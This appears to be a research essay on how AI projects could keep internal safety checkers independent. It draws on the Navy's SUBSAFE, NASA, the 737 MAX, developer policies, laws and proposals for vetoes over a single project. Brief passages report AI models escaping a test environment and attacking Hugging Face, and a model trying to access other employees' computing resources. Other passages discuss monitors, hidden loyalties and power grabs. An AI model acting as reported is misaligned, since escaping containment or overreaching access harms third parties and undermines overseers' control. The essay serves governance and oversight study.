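The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank on a test dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators never established the exact cause, but they suspected that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. The submarine had about 3,000 such joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors were allowed to test joints with a new ultrasonic method only if this didn't delay the ship. They tested 145 and found that 14 per cent were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were bad.

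*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, describes how the submarine programme divides responsibility at headquarters. Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and performance. A separate technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow exceptions, so a manager who is behind schedule can't relax a requirement. A third office, for safety and quality assurance, audits everyone who does the work, including headquarters itself. Before a submarine goes to sea, the certifying official must verify that all the parties agree, and discuss and resolve any dissent.

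The Navy also won't certify work without what it calls objective quality evidence, such as signed weld records and test results, no matter who did the work or how well. This makes collusion riskier than it would be if silence counted as approval, because a friendly inspector has to sign a false record, which an auditor may find years later. An AI project could adopt the same rule by refusing to release a model until auditors have signed for each required test. Somebody would still have to check that the signed results are true, as the invented readings in Gujarat show.

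The programme's record is impressive. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Between then and the 2003 testimony it lost only one more, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. But the three-way separation doesn't fully explain that record. The safety and quality office became independent only in 1985, 22 years into the programme, and no certified submarine had been lost before then. Submarine technology also changed over the same period. Sullivan, as the programme's own head of technical standards, also had a strong incentive to present it well.

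The office came out of a period of decline. Its audits and a review by senior engineers in the mid-1980s found that years of success had led to complacency, and that staff had started to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. An AI project whose first few models cause no disaster would face the same temptation. The Navy counters it partly with yearly training in which staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

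SUBSAFE is also narrow. It covers only whether a submarine keeps the water out and can return to the surface, and leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to other programmes. Engineers know what a sound weld looks like and can write it down. An AI project could begin with similar requirements, such as a complete log of the training data or a matching fingerprint of the weights. But there is no standard yet for determining whether a model has hidden goals, so a technical authority would have none to defend on that question.

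### NASA's safety offices

Two separate software teams gave the Space Shuttle some protection against programming errors, but not against physical damage. During the launch of the Shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the wing. The damaged Shuttle broke apart on its return, killing seven astronauts. Foam had struck Shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept these strikes without a sufficient engineering reason.

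According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the people responsible for safety depended on the programmes they were supposed to judge, and NASA had known this for years.

- After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices. Their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw.
- After the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office at headquarters, but its head lacked that authority and safety staff elsewhere still relied on other programmes for money.
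- In 1990, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were checking. It recommended central funding. NASA had still not introduced it when Columbia was lost.
- In 1999, a review team found the safety organisation insufficiently independent, and in 2002 a task force found that nobody independent had the authority to halt a critical part of a mission.

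The 2002 task force proposed a three-key system in which NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body would all have to approve a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop launch preparations or intervene during a flight. It also recommended an independent authority over technical requirements and all exceptions to them, much like the Navy's. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," one board member, Stephen Turcotte, said in Warwick's account for FlightGlobal. The Board warned that its changes would be "internally resisted". A later NASA document, *Organizational Structure*, conceded that the agency's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence.

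Two of the Board's findings show the risk of judging a checking system by its written rules. First, NASA's initial briefings described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the Board found that this didn't reflect reality. The second finding concerns the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created in 1967 as an independent overseer. In 1996, the panel reviewed a new contract that moved much of the safety work from NASA to a private company. Despite its independence, the panel found no unacceptable risk, at a time when the damage wasn't yet visible. Three years later, after several close calls, another team of reviewers was sharply critical.

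The engineers who assessed the foam strike while Columbia was in orbit had the right expertise but a vague mandate and little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The Board considered this the main reason communication was so poor. Central funding or a third key might not have saved the crew, because safety officers who shared the general view of foam would have turned their key as well.

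### Certifying the 737 MAX

Boeing employees did much of the regulator's checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' staff act on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Before both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from a single sensor.

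In its final report, published in September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39 per cent had experienced what they considered undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

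These employees had expertise and access that few outside inspectors could match, but they reported to Boeing managers who had a schedule to keep. The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused any particular approval, and some employees may have thought that reporting the test wasn't their job. Congress nevertheless addressed the problem in a December 2020 law that gave the FAA a say in who gets these jobs and allowed it to fine managers who interfere with the work.

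### Eight conditions

The models, the trial and the investigations suggest eight conditions for an internal checker in an AI project. An outsider who cannot train or audit a frontier model could still verify each condition, except where the test is to find a planted fault.

| Condition | What it prevents | How an outsider could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Own budget | Trainers or their managers starving a check that annoys them | Compare the staff and compute promised to the checkers with what they received, and see who can change the amount |
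| Own reporting line | A manager with a deadline deciding a checker's pay or promotion | Ask who signed the checkers' last appraisals, and follow the careers of those who delayed a release |
| Access by right | Trainers choosing the evidence | Pick files at random, and time how long a checker takes to open them |
| Power to stop work | Managers noting a warning and carrying on | Read the record of past stops and who lifted them, and hold an unannounced drill |
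| Protected dissent | Managers filtering out bad news on its way up | Survey the staff confidentially, and trace a sample of objections to their outcome |
| Rotation or random assignment | Long friendships, and trainers shopping for a lenient auditor | Make the random draw, or compare the list of assignments with it |
| Outside re-checks | Checkers concealing faults at no risk | Choose the sample and have a third party repeat the tests |
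| Enough expertise | Honest approval of work that the checker doesn't understand | Plant known faults and count how many the checkers find |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. A randomised trial supports random assignment, re-checks and central payment, which is one way to give a checker its own budget. The evidence for the power to stop work and for protected dissent comes mostly from disaster investigations, where hindsight makes every missing safeguard look decisive. Nobody has tested any of the eight conditions in an organisation that trains AI.

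Meeting only some of the conditions is also risky. NASA gave its safety office a seat at headquarters but no control over funding in the field. The employees who acted for the FAA had knowledge and access, but they reported to the company they were checking. An AI project can ignore even excellent reports from a well-funded auditor if the auditor has no power to stop a release.

Two of the conditions conflict. Rotation breaks up friendships, but an auditor needs months to understand how a team builds its models, and a project with two training teams has few places to rotate to. The project could keep its auditors in the profession and change which model, or part of a model, each one examines. Outside re-checks would then matter more, because the auditors would still know all the trainers. Rotating AI monitors takes almost no effort, since a project can start a fresh copy for every audit.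 An AI monitor also has no career to protect, but whoever controls its training has more influence over its judgements than any employer has over an auditor's.

The power to stop work can also corrupt a checker. An auditor who can hold up a release can demand something for letting it through, which is one reason Duflo and colleagues fixed the auditors' fees in advance. A project could require a written reason and evidence for every stop, and have someone outside both teams review the stop within days. The work should stay stopped during the review, because otherwise a manager could restart it just by asking for one.

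If the checkers have never stopped a training run, an outsider can't easily tell whether there was nothing to stop or the checkers knew that stopping one would end their careers. Planted faults and unannounced drills can help show which explanation is right. They would also show whether the chief executive accepts a stop that delays the project by a week, though this is a much easier test than a stop that would make the chief executive lose power.

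## What separation do AI developers have today?

Under their published rules, Anthropic and OpenAI meet some of the eight conditions for an honest internal checker. Both have specialists who assess how dangerous a model is, and both let outsiders repeat some of the tests. But neither's safety framework requires those specialists to work outside the teams that train the model. Anthropic's chief executive shares the final decision to go ahead, while OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes it alone.

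### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, the company's own experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the models that customers can use and the riskiest internal ones, including any that do large-scale research without human direction. Other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to continue with development or release. They send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint directors.

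The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If both must approve, the officer has a veto, which would meet the condition that a checker can stop work. But the policy gives the officer no fixed term and no special protection from dismissal.

The officer also has several jobs that the US Navy's submarine programme would give to different people. They approve development and release decisions, oversee the policy and its resources, interpret its unclear passages and receive reports that someone has broken it. Anthropic limits this conflict of interest by letting staff report anonymously, or to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic also promises to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees.

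Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report if the Trust requests it, or if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out something important. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They normally receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, when the chief executive and the officer have already approved it. Criticism may carry less weight at that point, as with the regulators of toxic chemicals. Anthropic hopes to have reviewers finish before the board considers the report, but doesn't yet require it.

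About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A reviewer could find the delay by checking dates, but would need to know how to test a model to notice the missing techniques.

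Anthropic promises less protection against its own staff. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard must withstand. In its current policy, it recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that would bind even a chief executive once AI can automate AI research, but it doesn't commit to adopting them alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

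One of Anthropic's commitments would matter most if it became the single project. Anthropic promises to delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Supporters of centralisation hope for this kind of extra caution. However, Anthropic itself would judge whether the argument was strong enough, and no rival would have a comparable model with which to test the argument. The promise also lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

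### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, separates advice from decisions. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and also sets the resources for safety work. A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

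OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and members. Members serve for one year, so anyone who keeps opposing releases depends on the people who wanted those releases for reappointment. The leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", according to the 2025 framework. These rules are old by industry standards, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, still refers readers to them for details of who decides.

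OpenAI gives its staff more power to interrupt a running model than to stop a release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new monitoring system for the company's most capable models. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the model unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

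Because a pause is the default, a researcher needs evidence to carry on, and nobody can dismiss an alarm by ignoring it. The weakness is that the research team, which may want its results, is one of the three that judge the alarm. Monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses, by OpenAI's estimate, so a project in a hurry might be tempted to skip it.

Since November 2026, OpenAI has also been trying out on-site assessors from four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually stop inspectors from moving straight into a job with the company they inspected, which could remove one hidden reward for leniency. OpenAI started this pilot voluntarily, so it could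 presumably also end it.

| Condition | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Own budget | The officer oversees resources, with no guaranteed sum | The chief executive or a delegate sets the resources |
| Own reporting line | No special protection for the officer's job | Leadership appoints the advisory group |
| Access by right | At least 200 staff see the full Risk Report | The advisory group reviews the relevant reports, and other staff can request a summary |
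| Power to stop work | The chief executive and the officer decide together | The group only advises, but teams should pause a model after an unresolved top-priority alert |
| Protected dissent | Anonymous reports, a choice of recipients and a promise of no retaliation | A policy for raising concerns, and a promise to investigate them |
| Rotation or random assignment | No rule for internal assessors | One-year terms in the advisory group, which leadership can renew |
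| Outside re-checks | Compulsory in two cases, plus a yearly check of procedures | A pilot with four outside organisations |
| Enough expertise | Subject experts write the assessment | Senior researchers lead the work on each main risk |

Both companies do best on expertise and worst on budgets and reporting lines, which were also the weak points of NASA's safety offices. This assessment covers only the companies' written rules, and NASA's written rules looked better than its practice.

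### Google

Google's recent reorganization shows how hard it can be to judge a reporting line from outside. In early September 2026, Google moved a team of about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind, the division that builds its Gemini models, and into global affairs. The team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports worries inside the company that the team would lose independence and be less able to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a concern about the team's access.

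There is a reasonable case for the move, because the people who assess Gemini no longer work for the people who build it. Columbia's investigators wanted a similar separation at NASA. But global affairs also handles lobbying and public policy, so the team's new managers have their own reasons to want favorable findings about Gemini. The team may also learn about problems later now that it is further from the engineers. Whether it gained or lost independence depends on who can now delay its reports and whether it can still open DeepMind's files without asking permission.

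Google also updated its safety framework that month, raising the security level for three kinds of dangerous capability and adding earlier warning levels for weapons and misalignment (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Such thresholds determine when a model needs more protection, but they don't by themselves give anyone outside the training teams the power to stop it. In the February 2025 version of the framework, Google left approval of response plans to internal bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council.

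### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three lines. In the first, the managers who run the business are responsible for the risks they create. In the second, specialists in risk and compliance help and challenge those managers. In the third, internal auditors check whether the first two lines are working and report to the board rather than to the chief executive.

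Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied this model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). The research and product teams would be the first line, and the safety, risk and legal teams the second. By this reading, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both belong to the second line, although the officer also helps make the decisions that a second line would challenge. The model can reveal risks that nobody covers because each team thinks another team covers them.

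Schuett argued for the third line in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), because the board is supposed to supervise the executives but learns most of what it knows from them. An internal audit team would give directors a second source. It could find safety procedures that exist on paper but don't work, and staff could take their concerns to it. The team would also check whether the people who search models for hidden objectives have the access they need, and whether anybody acts on what they find. It wouldn't do the searching itself, unlike the audit teams in earlier proposals.

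Schuett also notes that audits slow the company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the auditors may not know enough to recognise a bad practice. A more serious warning comes from Britain's parliamentary commission on banking standards, which concluded in 2013, after the financial crisis, that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibility had become blurred, and staff in the second and third lines had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. An AI auditor who earns a fraction of a star researcher's pay could easily have the same problem.

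Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names an internal audit department in its published governance rules. Anthropic regularly reviews its own compliance and hires an outside party for the yearly check. This covers part of the third line's work. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have had internal auditors for years, as large listed companies usually do. These departments traditionally concentrate on accounts and financial controls, so the existence of one doesn't show that it examines how the company trains its models.

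### Parallel teams inside AI companies

None of these checkers builds a rival model. Google is the clearest case of an AI company with two teams that built rival models. It founded Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, and both trained large language models. Google had two such teams because it bought a company that did similar work to one of its own teams, not because it wanted them to check each other.

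The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, partly for safety, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing. DeepMind had wanted protection from its owner, not a duty to inspect Google Brain's models.

In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers, including DeepMind itself, had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Within days, Google Brain announced its largest model, PaLM, which by DeepMind's formula was several times too large for the computing power used to train it. The error only wasted computing power, but it shows that a second team can find a fault in a method that everyone uses. The discovery can come late, however, if the teams learn of each other's results only after training is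 over.

Google merged its two AI teams, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said combining their people and giving them Google's computing power would speed up progress. If the leaders of a single project felt threatened by a foreign rival, they would have the same reason to merge its two teams. Google's decision suggests that parallel teams can be hard to keep separate when each wants a large share of the same chips.

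Some Chinese companies deliberately duplicate work. Tencent is known for "horse racing", in which several teams build competing versions of a product to find the best one quickly. The messaging app WeChat came out of such a contest around 2011. A safety check needs a second team to test the winning product, but the losing team usually has to move on after the contest.

### How safety teams have fared

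OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. In July 2023, it promised a new team called Superalignment a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, for research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Ten months later, both team leaders resigned and OpenAI broke up the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to products. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research. The promise was, in effect, an attempt to give the team a separate budget, but the team had no way to enforce it.

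In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done so at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that it still had the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

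Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now lead the work on each risk, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin objects that no single team has the whole picture any more. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, and specialists who work close to the research may spot problems sooner. But they may also come to see themselves as part of the project they assess. OpenAI's statement didn't mention a head of preparedness. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) had reported that the company was recruiting one the previous December, and OpenAI's rules from May still listed the post.

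In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group, saying this would help it develop AI responsibly at a larger scale. A company can always describe such a move as bringing safety closer to the engineers, and sometimes this is true. Whether the same people can still see the evidence and delay a release is a better test than the team's name.

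Anthropic kept its checkers but changed one of the promises they had to enforce. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, it replaced that commitment with plans for itself and recommendations for the industry, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. If Anthropic now justifies going ahead mainly by comparing itself with competitors, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Two months after the change, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews.

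Anthropic's reason for the change would not apply to a single project with no rivals anywhere. A national project could still cite a foreign competitor, and its leaders would be the main source of information about how close that competitor was.

### Checks that delayed a model

Only some checks have worked under pressure. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a planned launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

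By 2026, OpenAI was accepting longer delays. That summer, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff noticed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company suspended access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI used the failures to write new tests and add monitoring of the model's whole course of action. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of those missed cases, the model tried without good reason to enter computing resources that belonged to other employees.

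On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the level of hacking skill that its framework calls Critical, which requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level.

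The threshold clearly had an effect, and OpenAI applied it soon after the reported break-up of the team responsible for it. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, when Astra had probably reached Critical, OpenAI was still only planning the update. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The company was still working on the rules.

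On 30 September, Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It had moved the responsibility team only weeks earlier, so the move hadn't made Google unwilling to delay a model. An outside evaluator, Apollo Research, has assessed both Argon and Astra.

In all these cases, the leadership made or accepted the decision. An escaped model had just embarrassed OpenAI in public, and a model that is good at hacking also threatens the company that keeps it. The delays are therefore fairly good evidence that developers act on dangers that could hurt them soon. They provide much less evidence about whether an internal checker could stop a model if the chief executive disagreed.

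### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring independence. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable models, who can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks.

- Oversight can go to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
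- Ownership goes to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the heads of research or product.
- Support and monitoring can go to a chief risk officer or similar executive, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance can go to a head of internal audit, who informs the board whether the whole system is adequate.

This is essentially the three lines model with a board above it. These job titles are one accepted way to meet the requirement, so a developer can use others, and the Code allows for differences in how risky the models are. The Code also calls for tests by qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and can't find a suitable evaluator.

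Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, the relevant one here. The Code has limits even for companies that sign it. OpenAI's May 2026 framework, which is its public summary for the Code, names the directors of its Irish subsidiary as the overseers for EU purposes. The summary doesn't name anyone responsible for assurance, though the fuller version that goes to the European Commission might. Directors of a subsidiary are also in a weak position to overrule the parent company that trains the models.

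California relies mainly on disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow it. Developers must comply with their published frameworks and describe any use of outside assessors, but they don't have to use any. A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

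SB 53 gives checkers some protection. A developer may not punish employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates and inform directors every quarter. A data engineer who happened to find poisoned training examples might not be protected, because they might not count as someone who manages such risks. Other Californian law protects employees more generally, but mainly when they report lawbreaking.

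New York's RAISE Act has become similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The act doesn't require an internal auditor or a separate safety team.

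The fines are small. California can fine a developer up to 1 million dollars per violation. Its rules for large developers apply only to companies with revenue above 500 million dollars a year, so one fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. New York can fine a developer 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. For a company that hopes to release a model worth billions, damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

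OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI uses its May 2026 framework for California and its older Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California might have trouble using SB 53 to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary document.

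## What stops the leadership from overruling the checks?

A single project's training teams, auditors and monitors may use different data and methods, but they all answer to the same leadership. If the leadership turns against the checks, it can disable all of them at once. Suppose the auditors have blocked a model that the chief executive wants to release. The chief executive can replace the head of audit or suspend the rule that lets auditors block a release, without having to prove the auditors wrong. Both are within a manager's normal powers, and the people most likely to object work for the chief executive.

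Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson put the objection more generally in their 2024 note for Forethought. A company with rivals must keep offering good systems or lose its customers, and its chief executive can't order the rivals to stop competing. Inside a merged project, checks and balances would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the leadership could reverse them more easily. They considered several checks, including limits on the project's right to lobby, buy advertisements or invest in media companies. But they had seen no plan that was nearly robust enough, and they asked what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful.

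A new project needs money, staff and legal permission, so its leaders have good reason to promise checks. If the project succeeds, it may need much less from anyone else, and its leaders may then have less reason to keep those promises, just when its models are most dangerous. Even an honest leader may decide that the project can do without the checks if they believe that a foreign rival is a few weeks behind.

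Forethought's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but gives three reasons to build them anyway. A leader acting alone can't remove some of them, such as government oversight. Others are harder to remove if they place little burden on the project and many people understand why they exist. And a leader who never gets an easy opportunity to seize power may never seriously consider it. How well these reasons answer the objection depends on what a leader would have to do to remove each safeguard, and whose help they would need.

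### A board and an inspector general created by law

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts to oversee a government project. The project would need the board's approval to train a model at a new scale, and to use a finished model for each type of research. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to continue. A few doubters on the board could therefore hold up the project, whereas under today's company rules a doubter usually has to persuade the chief executive to stop.

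The proposal draws on nuclear oversight. In 1945, the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee took advice from four physicists, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants, has up to five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants binding powers, more like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners.

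On a five-member board, a two-thirds supermajority means four votes. If the same party limit applied, a president's party couldn't approve a dangerous model by itself. But a president could leave two seats empty, and then two of the three remaining members would be enough. Congress could prevent this by requiring four votes however many seats are filled, which would also give a president who wanted approvals a reason to fill the empty seats.

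Creating an oversight board by law doesn't necessarily protect its members from being fired. In June 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, have also been dismissed. They can demand records, issue subpoenas and receive complaints from whistleblowers, and the Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with AI expertise, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. But in January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors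 general.

A statutory board or inspector general would therefore restrain the head of the project better than the president. The head of the project couldn't dismiss either one. A president might be able to, but would face a public dispute and a lawsuit that could outlast the training run. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is mainly about technical safety and doesn't cover the concentration of power. It does include a division to prepare responses to an attempted power grab inside the project, but that division would also be part of the project.

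### Who would look for a loyalty to the president?

Most of the officials who could test a government project's models also work for the president. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the government bodies able to evaluate frontier models, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already answer to the president. Their officials have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but no such incentive to look for one that favours their own superiors.

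The think tank accepts that such a loyalty could arise without anyone ordering it. AI companies rely on the executive branch for contracts, export licences and security approvals, and it also decides whether to bring antitrust cases against them. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier developers worth up to 200 million dollars each. A company that depends on the government in these ways may guess what officials would like and shape its models accordingly. Officials with access to a model for testing can also use that access to influence it.

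The main evidence for this is an analogy with the pandemic, when Biden administration officials pressed social media companies to remove posts they considered misinformation. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed their rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The case shows that an administration may use its leverage over technology companies. It is weaker evidence that a company would plant a hidden loyalty, which is much harder to excuse than deleting posts. But the conflict of interest would be greater in a government project, where the developer, the evaluator and the largest customer might all answer to one president.

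The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to give the testing to the Government Accountability Office, which is Congress's own auditor, or to a new body with similar protection. A president can't dismiss the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term, but can refuse to give the office information. In 2002, the office sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of a task force on energy policy. A judge dismissed the case, and the office didn't appeal. An AI evaluator would be harder to shut out if it held its own copies of the weights and the training log.

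Oversight by several branches of government could also bring in people with a motive to expose abuses. Forethought wants legislative committees and courts to oversee a central project, and the project to share information with representatives of every major party. Members of the opposition would want to expose a model that was loyal to the president. But they would need technical staff to find it, and the president could try to delay the staff's security clearances. Courts and committees are also slow. If AI made research ten times faster, the project could make five years' progress during a six-month lawsuit.

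### Giving other countries a veto

Allied governments don't answer to the president. William MacAskill's 2026 plan for an international project, published by Forethought, would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including what goals to train into the models and when to deploy them, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine countries MacAskill names. Appointing and dismissing the people who run the checks would also have to count as major decisions, because otherwise the United States could replace those people alone.

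Voting rules are no use if the United States takes over the data centres, so MacAskill adds physical protections. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six members agreed.

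A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 shows how such a rule can work. The project stores the decryption key as a number s, chooses five other numbers at random and uses them to draw a curve:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

Each country receives one point on the curve. Six points are enough to work out the whole curve, including s. With five points, every value of s fits equally well, so five countries together learn nothing about the key. A company could use a smaller version to require, for example, that an auditor, a director and a regulator all approve any training run that removes a model's safeguards.

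Encryption can stop a leader from decrypting the weights without the other key holders, but not from pressuring them. Suppose the United States wants the weights decrypted, and each of the other eight countries has an even chance of giving in. If they decide independently, at least five will give in 36 per cent of the time. Requiring all eight to agree would cut the chance to 0.4 per cent, but any one country could then block harmless uses too. In practice, countries that all rely on the United States for defence might give in together. In a company, the chief executive might appoint every key holder.

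The lock protects the weights only while they are encrypted. To run the model, the project has to decrypt them somewhere, and whoever controls those machines may be able to copy them. Soldiers could also take over the American data centres and disconnect the switches. The other countries would still have their half of the computing power, so this arrangement would constrain the leadership more than a written rule would. But it would take years to build, and the United States would have to accept it before knowing how much power it was giving up.

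### What the founders of Anthropic can overrule

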